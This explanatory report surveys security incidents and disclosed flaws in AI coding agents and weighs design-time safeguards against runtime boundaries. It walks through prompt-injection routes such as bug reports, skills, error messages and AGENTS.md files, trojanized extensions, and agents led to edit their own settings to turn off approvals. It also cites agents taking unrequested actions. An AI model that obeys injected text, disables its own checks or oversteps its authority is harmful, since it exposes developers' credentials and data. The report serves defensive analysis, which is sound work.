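# Security incidents in AI coding agents and what they reveal about runtime boundaries

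## What are coding agents, and what is a runtime boundary?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and calls other tools to complete a software task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor. Each combines a model with an agent program, which is ordinary software that sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Developers use coding agents on their own computers, on cloud machines and in the automated pipelines that build and test software.

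Coding agents pose an unusual security problem because they read material that strangers can write, such as a public bug report, and then run commands with the authority of the developer who started them. In 2025 and 2026, attackers exploited this in real systems, and some agents destroyed data with no attacker involved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the problem and reports that contestants at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

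Much of the debate is about where to put protections. Developers can try to make the model and the code it handles trustworthy before the agent starts work. They can also set a runtime boundary, which limits what the agent can read, change, run or reach while it works.

### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent works through a request. The agent program combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool call, the agent program makes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call. Anything a command prints or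 the agent reads from a file therefore becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a shared code base. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar sequence for a request to fix failing tests. The agent might take the following steps.

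| Step | What the agent reads | What runs | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the request | The developer's message, the standing instructions, the project's own instruction file | The agent program | The developer's account on the computer |
| Reproduce the bug | The bug report, the error output | The test suite and every library it loads | The developer's account on the computer |
| Find the cause | Source files, perhaps a web page of documentation | Search commands | The developer's account on the computer |
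| Repair it | The files that need changing | File edits | The developer's account on the computer |
| Test again | The new test output | Code that the model has just written | The developer's account on the computer |
| Open the pull request | The changes and the project's history | Git, the version-control program | The developer's account at the code host, through a stored credential |

The last column hardly changes, which causes much of the trouble. An operating system checks which account started a process, so it cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the model requested. A code host such as GitHub likewise checks the credential and treats the agent's requests as the developer's.

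A test suite is a program, and running it executes code from the project's contributors and from every library it loads. A developer who agrees to "run the tests" agrees to run all of that code. The second test run also executes new code that perhaps no person has read.

This task needs the project folder, the test tools and the right to propose one change. An agent on a developer's machine can usually reach a good deal more. Anthropic's own description of the access that Claude Code gains is "Any command you could run". NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes the same point about coding agents in general, and names several of the things that an attacker would look for. A typical machine holds:

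- source code, often from several projects and often confidential;
- SSH keys, which are files that log their holder in to other computers and to code hosts;
- cloud tokens, which can start, change or delete an organisation's servers and data;
- publishing rights, usually a token with which the developer releases new versions of a software package to everyone who uses it;
- local services, such as a test database or the container system Docker. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives access to the whole host, meaning the computer on which the agent runs.

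A default installation protects few of these from the agent. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* states that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach authentication keys and protected data.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the task above, a stranger could write such text into the bug report. NVIDIA lists other routes, including pull requests, a project's change history, the instruction files that agents load at the start, and responses from external tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody has found a complete fix. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in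 which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can accept commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Agent programs label parts of the prompt as coming from the system, the developer or the user, and the labels carry different weights, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges. On this view, designers should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model may be able to use every tool the model can call.

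### Three classes of safeguard

A design-time safeguard is a protection set before the agent runs, such as model training, system instructions, code review or a fixed plugin version. In the bug-fixing task, training matters when the model reads the bug report, because a well-trained model is more likely to ignore an instruction hidden there. Model developers have made progress on this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the documentation of the models that followed, notes a further improvement.

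A permission check is a runtime boundary that the agent program applies itself, either by matching an action against a list or by asking the user. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before the agent runs the test suite. A developer who tires of being asked can add the test command to a list of allowed commands, which the agent program runs without approval.

Isolation is a runtime boundary enforced from outside the model and the agent program, for example by the operating system, a virtual machine, a network filter or a separate credential broker. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it works inside a sandbox, which confines a process to certain files, programs and network addresses. The developer's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, so a misled agent cannot leak it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that when the agent submits its change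 for a pull request, Git presents a limited credential to a proxy, which attaches the real token only after checking that the change is going to the configured branch.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes the two kinds of runtime boundary. Permission modes determine whether an action runs, while isolation restricts what it can reach once it is running. As NVIDIA points out, an agent program can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor it once control passes to other programs, and a test suite may start dozens of them. Operating system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine have no network access by default and can write only to the workspace, the project folder in which the agent may work. Under those settings, a malicious library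 could still run during the tests, but it would have no direct way to send the developer's files to its author.

The classes overlap in places. A command list belongs with the permission checks because the agent program applies it to each command as the agent acts, even though writing the list in advance resembles design-time work.

Classifiers and reviewer agents are harder to categorize because they act at runtime but depend on a model's judgement, which in turn depends on training. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Codex has an optional reviewer agent that judges requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic describes its classifier as a control on individual actions and not an isolation boundary. That seems right, since an attacker who can mislead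 one model may be able to mislead another.

A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own limits. An agent may therefore run a test suite in isolation and, two steps later, call a tool that has no isolation. A useful test for any control is whether it would still hold if the model and the agent program both did exactly what an attacker wanted.

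### Why execution security is a separate question

Research on prompt injection mostly studies what a model will say or decide. Rashidi distinguishes this from execution security, which concerns what happens once the model's decision reaches the operating system. He argues that solving one problem does not solve the other. A perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if the system permits it, for example by running an innocent-looking test suite that loads a malicious library. And an attacker who succeeds in injecting a prompt gains nothing if the system refuses the action that the model then requests.

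The organisers of Pwn2Own made the same distinction in their rules. A qualifying attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository (a project's stored code), and exploit a flaw in the agent during ordinary use. They excluded manipulations of the model that crossed no security boundary and attacks that needed the user to have switched permissions off.

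However, a runtime boundary protects against a misled model only when it blocks the model's action, and it must allow the actions that the task requires. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a file and propose the change can also weaken a security check in that file. Anthropic says that in its own sandboxes, an agent can still modify the code if the project folder is writable, and anything the agent can read can leak through any permitted network route.

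Agents also overstep without any attacker. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which researchers counted actions that were harmless in intent but unrequested. When they removed the sentence stating what the agent had authority to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission for each of those actions, so a permission check would not have stopped them. Preventing them still depends on model behaviour and human review.

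### What the evidence can prove

Reports about coding agents mix real attacks with laboratory exercises. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a public database, sorts its records into events in the wild, safety failures, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. It records separately whether anyone was harmed. A simpler division into incidents, disclosed vulnerabilities and measurements is enough for judging runtime boundaries.

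An incident is an event outside a research demonstration in which a real system was compromised or damaged, or in which an attacker targeted one. It proves that a path to harm existed in a setup that people really used. Incidents cannot show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many agents met the same conditions without harm or how many victims did not report it. To show that another safeguard would have worked, someone has to reconstruct the path and find the step that the safeguard would have blocked.

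A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that researchers demonstrated and reported, whether or not anyone is known to have exploited it. It proves that an assumption was false in a particular version of a product. Rashidi checked four such flaws, all since patched, against the US National Vulnerability Database. Two were in Claude Code, and both concerned the time between a user opening an unfamiliar project and deciding to trust it. Such findings are strong evidence that a boundary could fail, but they don't show that anyone outside the research exploited the flaw.

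Measured success rates apply only to the conditions of the test. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. In a system that the model operated through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

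The choice of attacks matters as much as the setting. In August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate against auto mode at 80%. A system can score very well on a benchmark and still be vulnerable to a single attack like this one, because the score is an average over the attacks that the benchmark's makers collected.

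Rashidi finds a similar weakness in research on defences. The papers that propose isolation or access control test their systems against attacks their own authors devised, and none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Researchers who examined 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub found that 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A defence that stopped every attack in its own paper may do much worse against attacks devised by others.

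Many of the reports also come from firms that sell defences. Enkrypt AI sells security for AI systems. Endor Labs published *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, a report of its own tests of a coding agent, on a website that also offers governance products for coding agents. One exception is *Exploit Brief*, which describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex and comes from the AI Now Institute, a research institute with no security product to sell. A finding can be true even if the firm reporting it has a commercial interest, and who found a flaw hardly matters once the agent's maker issues a patch. The interest matters more for what a firm chooses to test, how severe it calls the result and which remedy it recommends. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for sellers who understand how their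 product reduces the risk.

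## How have attackers tampered with the agents and their plugins?

Developers often install a coding agent as an extension, which is an add-on for a code editor. They get it from an online marketplace, and the editor usually updates it automatically. The agent can have its own add-ons, such as plugins and skills. A plugin is a package of tools and settings. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when it is relevant to a task.

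Approval prompts and command lists are part of the agent software, so an attacker who changes that software before it reaches the developer can bypass them without misleading a model. In July 2025 an outsider got malicious code into Amazon's coding agent, and in October 2026 an attacker distributed a fake copy of Anthropic's. Malicious plugins and skills also spread through several marketplaces in 2026, and researchers showed that four leading agents could install the wrong version of a reviewed plugin.

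### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, as an extension for Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an outsider added a prompt to the extension's public source code. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and AWS shipped it to users in version 1.84.0.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to a GitHub token in the configuration of CodeBuild, the service that automatically builds the extension. The token had more permissions than the job needed. The attacker used it to commit code directly to the extension's repository, and the release process included that code with the rest. AWS had in effect assumed that a credential meant for building the software could not change it, and that anything in the repository was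 fit to publish.

Press reports at the time dated the commit to July 13 and the release to July 17. AWS published its bulletin on July 23 and updated it two days later. The same press reports put the extension's installs at nearly a million across all versions. AWS did not state how many people received version 1.84.0.

According to AWS, the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The news site BleepingComputer, however, mentioned reports that the code had run without doing harm. The person who claimed responsibility told another site, 404 Media, that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security, so the error may have been deliberate. In all of these accounts, AWS had no control that stopped the code once it was in the release, and users escaped harm because the code was defective.

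AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution, but installed copies still contained the prompt, so AWS asked users to remove them, along with any versions that other developers had built from the same code.

The attacker's use of a prompt attracted attention, but the attack did not need one. Someone who can publish code inside an extension can write code that deletes files directly. A model trained to refuse destructive requests might have stopped this prompt, but it would not have stopped ordinary malicious code in the same place.

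### The Cursor marketplace breach, October 2026

The editor Cursor has its own extension marketplace. On October 29, 2026, that marketplace served a false copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes how the attacker got there from a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
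2. The key gave read-only access to stored traces, which are records of coding agent sessions. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. The attacker copied them.
3. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
4. With those credentials the attacker entered some of the online services that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
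5. One credential from this internal data opened the cache, the server that keeps copies of extensions for quick delivery. The attacker placed the false extension there.

Fireworks has described two breaches, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The company discovered the first on October 6 and attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The second began on October 23 with an attack on a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. The intruders took customers' secrets in the first breach and datasets in the second. Cursor's account does not give the date its key was stolen, so it is unclear which breach exposed the key. Other customers were also affected, including the software company Notion.

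The third step is specific to coding agents. Because command output goes into the prompt, a password that appears on screen can end up in the session record. A company that keeps these records for training then holds its customers' credentials, whether it meant to or not. Cursor said that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed, which was enough because the attacker needed only a few that worked.

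The read-only restriction on the storage area also gave little protection. It stopped the attacker from altering the traces, but reading them was enough to reach systems where other credentials allowed changes.

#### What the false extension did

Cursor's *Security notice*, issued on the day of the attack, puts the exposure between about 2:27 a.m. and 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected copies. The notice named only version 2.1.313 and reported no evidence that other versions were affected. Two weeks later Cursor added 2.1.312, so users with that version who relied on the first notice could have wrongly thought their computers were safe. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that version 2.1.314 replaced the compromised extension.

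The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. Cursor found that it did the following:

- collected details of the computer and its user, including the account name, working folders, email address for Git and public internet address. It took the names of environment variables, where developers often keep secrets, but not their values;
- tried to add the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that may log in, switch on the computer's SSH service and open a connection through which the attacker could enter from outside;
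- installed background scripts that would restart the connection about once a minute, and reported back to the attacker's server.

The harm was limited partly because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows computers, and partly because the malicious code contained errors. Cursor concluded that the attempt to open remote access would fail unless someone had started the editor with administrator rights, which is unusual. Cursor then had the cloud provider take the attacker's server offline. The extension still installed the key and the background scripts and sent off the details it had collected. Cursor warned that, although the list of collected data was short, the attacker could have used the backdoor to steal credentials later.

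As in the Amazon case, the attacker's mistakes helped limit the damage. The requirement for administrator rights is better evidence that runtime boundaries help, because the operating system enforced it against code that was already running on the computer and that no review or marketplace check had caught.

#### What the attacker did not reach

The fake copies existed only in Cursor's cache. Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that Cursor says never held the malware. Anthropic had not published the copies, and the attack did not use a flaw in Claude Code. The editor evidently accepted what the cache delivered without comparing it with the original. Checking it against a fingerprint of the file on Open VSX would have exposed the substitution, as long as the attacker could not change the fingerprint too.

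The editor itself was also unaffected. Cursor releases it from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never entered, and the keys that sign its releases were not among the stolen credentials. If one set of credentials had covered both systems, the attacker might have been able to send a tampered editor to every Cursor user.

In response, Cursor deactivated the key it had given Fireworks, moved its model traffic elsewhere, replaced all credentials in its internal systems and rebuilt the extension marketplace. It also added scanning for secrets in its repositories and other internal data and, where its suppliers allowed it, restricted the network locations from which a credential works. That restriction would address the first step most directly, because a stolen key would not work from an attacker's computer. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on November 1, and blocked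 it.

### Plugin4Shell and the promise of a pinned plugin

Developers sometimes pin an add-on to a specific version to avoid a bad update. Pinning by version number gives limited protection because the number is only a label. In the case of the fake Claude Code extension, the attacker's copies had ordinary version numbers.

A commit hash is a stronger identifier. Git, the system in which most plugins store their code, gives every saved snapshot of a project a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. Changing the code changes the hash. Pinning a plugin to a commit means recording the hash of a snapshot that somebody has reviewed and installing only that snapshot. This ensures that the code that runs is the code the reviewer read, even if the plugin's owner turns hostile or loses control of the repository. The code may still be unsafe if the reviewer missed something.

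In September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security firm AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the agent would install and report as the pinned version. Because the agents could fetch plugins automatically, the victim did not have to click on anything.

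According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, one added line is enough to fix this. After fetching the code, the agent program calculates which snapshot it has and stops if that differs from the pin. The agent's maker has to add this check. AIR explains that the agent program resolves the pin on the user's own computer, so a marketplace can block some forms of the attack but not all of them.

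| Agent | State of the repair |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix on September 21, 2026, and no public report of one since |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the program |

Constantin is the source for the first two releases and the position of the other two. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a later account dated October 6, also names the first two.

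Plugin4Shell is a disclosed vulnerability, and no attack using it has come to light. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim would have seen a normal installation at the expected commit and had little reason to investigate.

The attack also requires the attacker to control the repository of a plugin that the victim already uses. This is a demanding condition, and AIR's headline about "millions of agents" omits it. A plugin's author has that control from the start, but an outsider would have to take over the repository. AIR argues from its earlier research that getting such control is feasible. It counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories had been taken over. In a separate experiment, it published its own malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. These numbers come from a company that sells a marketplace for vetted plugins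 and a filter for them, and that says its customers were safe from Plugin4Shell. But two of the four makers issued fixes, which is good evidence that the check was missing.

Attackers had been putting malicious add-ons into agents' marketplaces for months, so AIR's description of the flaw as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is true only on a narrow reading.

### Malicious plugins and skills

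#### The JetBrains campaign

In June 2026 the security firm Aikido found at least 15 malicious plugins on the JetBrains Marketplace, which supplies plugins for JetBrains code editors. All of them posed as AI coding assistants. Pinning would not have helped the victims, because the plugins were already malicious when they were published. *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Steal API Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they worked as advertised, answering questions, reviewing code and writing tests. To use one, the developer pasted in an API key, a credential that lets a program call a paid AI service. The plugin needed the key for its stated purpose, so the request looked routine. When the developer saved the settings, the plugin also sent the key to the attacker's server.

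The first plugins appeared in October 2025, so the campaign ran for about eight months. SC Media's *Malicious JetBrains Plugins Steal AI API Keys from Developers* reports that they came from seven vendor accounts. Together they had about 70,000 installs, but there may have been fewer victims. The Hacker News' *Malicious JetBrains Plugins Steal AI API Keys* notes that two plugins had more than 25,000 downloads each and that the counts may not be authentic. Also, anyone who installed a plugin without entering a key did not have one stolen this way.

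Aikido suspects that the operators resold the keys, according to Muncaster, but the purpose of the campaign remains unconfirmed. The plugins had a paid tier that gave users a key for free calls to a model after a small payment. If those keys came from other users, the victims were paying for the model calls that the operators sold. Stolen access to AI services can be valuable. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent use of these services cost single organisations more than $100,000 in a day.

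JetBrains received the reports on June 16, 2026. It removed the plugins, blocked their publishers and used its own servers to disable the copies already installed in people's editors. This went further than AWS's response, which relied on users to remove the bad version. Disabling a plugin does not protect keys that were already taken, so JetBrains also told users to treat every key they had entered as exposed and to revoke it.

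#### Skills in public registries

The malicious part of a skill may be written in plain English. The best-known case involved ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In February 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc added fake productivity skills to the registry that installed credential-stealing software. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting such files, cites 1,184 malicious packages, while *SKILLLITE* (2026), another detection paper, cites more than 800. Both put the share at roughly 20% of the registry, so the counts may come from different stages of its growth.

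A fifth is far above the rate in a larger survey that *SKILLLITE* also cites, in which researchers collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about 0.16%. The rates probably differ because ClawHavoc was a concentrated attack on one registry, and because the larger survey counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had verified. Neither figure measures a developer's actual risk, which depends on how often people install the malicious skills.

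In June 2026, according to *SKILLLITE*, the European Union's computer emergency team described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that led developers and their agents through malicious installation steps. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered findings by the security firm Zenity Labs about attackers who cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The clones would have passed a review on the first day, but pinning a skill to the reviewed commit is meant to keep out code added afterward.

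#### How readily agents follow a malicious skill

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, measured what happens after a developer adds a malicious skill. They took 471 attack commands for Linux from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which gave 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a step the agent had to complete before starting work. The researchers placed the files in a project and asked two agents, Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app there.

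Yang and colleagues report that, across 5,629 completed runs, the skill files "exploited" Gemini CLI in 95.5% to 96.1% of cases and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. It made little difference which model had written the description. The agents explicitly recognised the danger and refused in only 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other unexploited runs, the agent overlooked the step or mentioned it without committing to it. Qwen Code accepted some commands much less often than others. It accepted 38.5% of those that would have sent data off the computer, while Gemini CLI accepted 95.5%.

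A run counted as "exploited" if the agent declared that it would carry out the command, even if the command never ran. The researchers confirmed actual execution in only one run. They attribute this to the 120-second limit on each run and a sandbox that tended towards read-only access. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish an agent that ran out of time from one that would have failed or changed course. The rates therefore measure the agents' willingness to comply and are weak evidence of how often a computer would have been harmed.

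The declared intentions were hard to score. The team used three language models as judges and took the majority verdict. On Qwen Code the judges agreed no better than chance, and their individual estimates ranged from 22.4% to 94.8%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand, without seeing the verdicts, and got 70.9% for Qwen Code and 95.5% for Gemini CLI. This supports the majority figures, although it relies on one person's reading.

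Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because a real attacker could use subtler wording. But the test may also have made compliance more likely. The researchers told the agents to review the project's files for available skills and execute the necessary steps without interaction, and they turned off every approval prompt. The tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 Coder Plus, so the rates don't carry over to Claude Code, Codex or the strongest models of late 2026. The low rate at which agents recognized dangerous instructions seems the finding most likely to last. An agent has good reason to follow a skill, since the user supplied it for that purpose, and a dangerous instruction in a skill can look much like a legitimate one.

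The researchers recommend human approval for risky actions and a scanner that checks each skill before the agent loads it. The scanner, which they have not validated, would compare a skill's description with what its scripts do. Most of the tested agents failed to make that comparison themselves.

### Why a sandbox for commands does not confine an extension

A sandbox around the agent's commands affects skills and extensions very differently. When a skill tells the agent to run something, the agent normally uses its shell tool, so the sandbox applies to that command. If the sandbox blocks network access, a skill that persuades the model to send off a password file still cannot get the file out by that route. The model's high willingness to comply, which Yang and colleagues found, then matters less.

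The editor loads an extension's code and runs it under the developer's account, outside the sandbox. The fake Claude Code extension collected information and installed its scripts without any request from a model, so there was no tool call for a permission check to inspect and no agent command for a sandbox to confine. The JetBrains plugins sent away a key that the developer had typed into them, and even a perfectly confined shell would not have prevented this.

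Plugins for the agents themselves raise the same problem. AIR points out that they inherit the permissions of the employee who runs the agent, so a malicious plugin does not need to break out of anything. The Codex sandbox leaves a similar gap because it does not cover outside tools.

In many setups, the agent program also decides which commands run in the sandbox and with what settings. An attacker who has replaced that program can leave the sandbox off while the developer sees the usual interface. Limits that still work after such an attack have to come from something the extension cannot reconfigure, such as the operating system's rule on administrator rights in the Cursor case, or a virtual machine that contains the editor and all its extensions.

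Cursor warned affected users that the fake extension's background scripts could keep running after it was uninstalled. It advised them to isolate any computer that showed signs of infection, consider rebuilding it, and use a different machine to replace every credential that computer could access.

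## How does text that an agent reads turn into an action?

An attacker who cannot tamper with a coding agent or its plugins can still write text that the agent will read. That text leads to an action only if it causes the model to request a tool call and the agent program then makes that call.

### The path from text to tool call

In the bug-fixing task described earlier, a stranger's bug report could contain a hidden instruction to send a credentials file to an outside server. Different safeguards apply at each stage between the agent reading that instruction and acting on it.

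| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The stranger posts the bug report | A reviewer or scanner that notices the instruction |
| Reading | The agent program copies the report into the prompt | A design that keeps strangers' text away from the model that chooses the tools |
| Decision | The model requests a command that would send the file | Model training and system instructions |
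| Check | The agent program consults its command list, the user or a classifier | A permission check that refuses the command |
| Execution | The operating system runs the command | A sandbox that hides the file |
| Effect | The data leaves the computer | A network filter that blocks unknown addresses |

Malicious instructions are hard to scan for because they can be ordinary prose. Google Cloud describes traditional security tools as effectively blind to them and offers a service that uses AI to judge what a file is meant to do. Sometimes the repository contains little for a scanner to find. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed Claude Code a project with no obvious malicious code and a normal-looking setup procedure. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that the agent followed the procedure, fetched the harmful code from elsewhere and ran it, which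 gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

At the decision stage, where the model encounters an instruction can matter more than how it is worded. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents byte-for-byte identical malicious text in three places and measured how often the agents carried out the action the attacker wanted.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
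|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent that is debugging has to act on error messages, and many genuine ones explain how to fix the problem, so an instruction in an error message looks like part of the job. The attacker in this experiment controlled a live part of the software under development, such as a service run by another team, which is harder to arrange than posting a bug report. The researchers also used a simple research agent for this comparison instead of a commercial product. Even so, the experiment shows that where an instruction appears can determine whether a model follows it.

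### Agents that could change their own settings

At the check stage, the agent program decides whether to run the action the model requested. In several 2025 products, injected text could first lead the agent to change the settings that control this decision.

The best-documented case is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) *GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the flaw worked in Visual Studio Code. Copilot asked for approval before running commands, but it could create and edit files in the workspace without asking, and it saved the changes immediately. Those files could include the project's settings file, where an experimental option turned off all confirmations. Text injected into a source file could therefore lead Copilot to turn on that option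 and then run the attacker's command.

Editing a project file was no safer than running a command if the file controlled what the agent could run, though Microsoft had assumed otherwise. Rehberger found other project files with the same weakness, including those that define automated tasks and connections to outside tools. He also warned that when developers use several agents on one project, one agent could rewrite another's configuration.

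Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August updates. According to Rashidi, the fixed version of Visual Studio 2022 is 17.14.12. MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an August 13, 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the potential technical impact as total but listed no exploitation. The assessment came very soon after the fix, so it cannot rule out later attacks on people who had not updated.

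Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54135, which researchers at Aim Security reported the same summer. Cursor required approval before its agent edited some sensitive configuration files, but not before the agent created them. If a project did not yet have a file listing its MCP servers, injected text could lead the agent to create one, and Cursor would then start whatever program was listed in it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

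AWS's coding editor, Kiro, had the same kind of problem. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-019, says injected instructions could lead to code execution through Kiro's own settings files or its MCP settings. Kiro did not require confirmation in either of its modes, Autopilot or Supervised. Version 0.1.42, released on August 1, 2025, and later versions require it in Supervised mode. The bulletin mentions no confirmation for Autopilot, so the fix depends on which mode the developer chooses. AWS says the attack required local access to the system. Rehberger, who reported it, classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text arrives in material the agent reads.

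In all three products, a project file also controlled the agent's permissions. Better training would have made the model less likely to edit that file. An operating system rule that made the file read-only for the agent would have stopped the edit even if the injected text had misled the model. The rule would need to cover every file that controls permissions, including files that did not exist yet.

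### Commands that seemed too harmless to check

The same AWS bulletin covers two flaws in Amazon Q Developer that did not involve changing settings. Amazon Q ran some common commands without confirmation, apparently because they normally only search files or print text. But a malicious file could lead the agent to use them to run an attacker's code. AWS says the developer had to have a chat session open and deliberately access the malicious file. Invisible characters could also hide part of a command from the user. On July 17, 2025, AWS released a version that asks for confirmation before running these commands.

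The second flaw could leak data through network diagnostic commands. These commands look up internet names, and each lookup sends the name to a server. An attacker who runs that server can receive data the agent has put in the name. AWS describes the exposed data as metadata, while the title of Rehberger's post refers to secrets. AWS added a confirmation step for these commands on July 29.

In both cases, AWS had assumed that a command was safe because of its usual purpose, and it responded by making the agent ask users for approval more often. That helps only if users can recognise a dangerous request, and approval prompts have a poor record. A network filter would work regardless of the command's purpose, but it would have to cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary web connections.

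AWS thanked Rehberger and others for reporting the issues, and its bulletin mentions no victims. The flaws in Copilot, Cursor, Kiro and Amazon Q are all disclosed vulnerabilities.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Many coding agents automatically load a file of standing instructions from the folder where they start. Codex looks for one called AGENTS.md. In a case from October 2026, an attacker targeted a real user with such a file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, reports that the firm found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

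VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. An instruction near the end told the agent to install a software package before starting the user's task. The instruction presented the package as a tool the agent needed, but the package was malicious. The agent tried to install it, and Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, no longer carries it.

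The file did no known harm to this customer, but the case still counts as an incident because somebody targeted a real computer and the agent began to comply. Forever could not establish how the file got onto the computer. The firm showed that a website can save such a file to a visitor's computer without a click, which is a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

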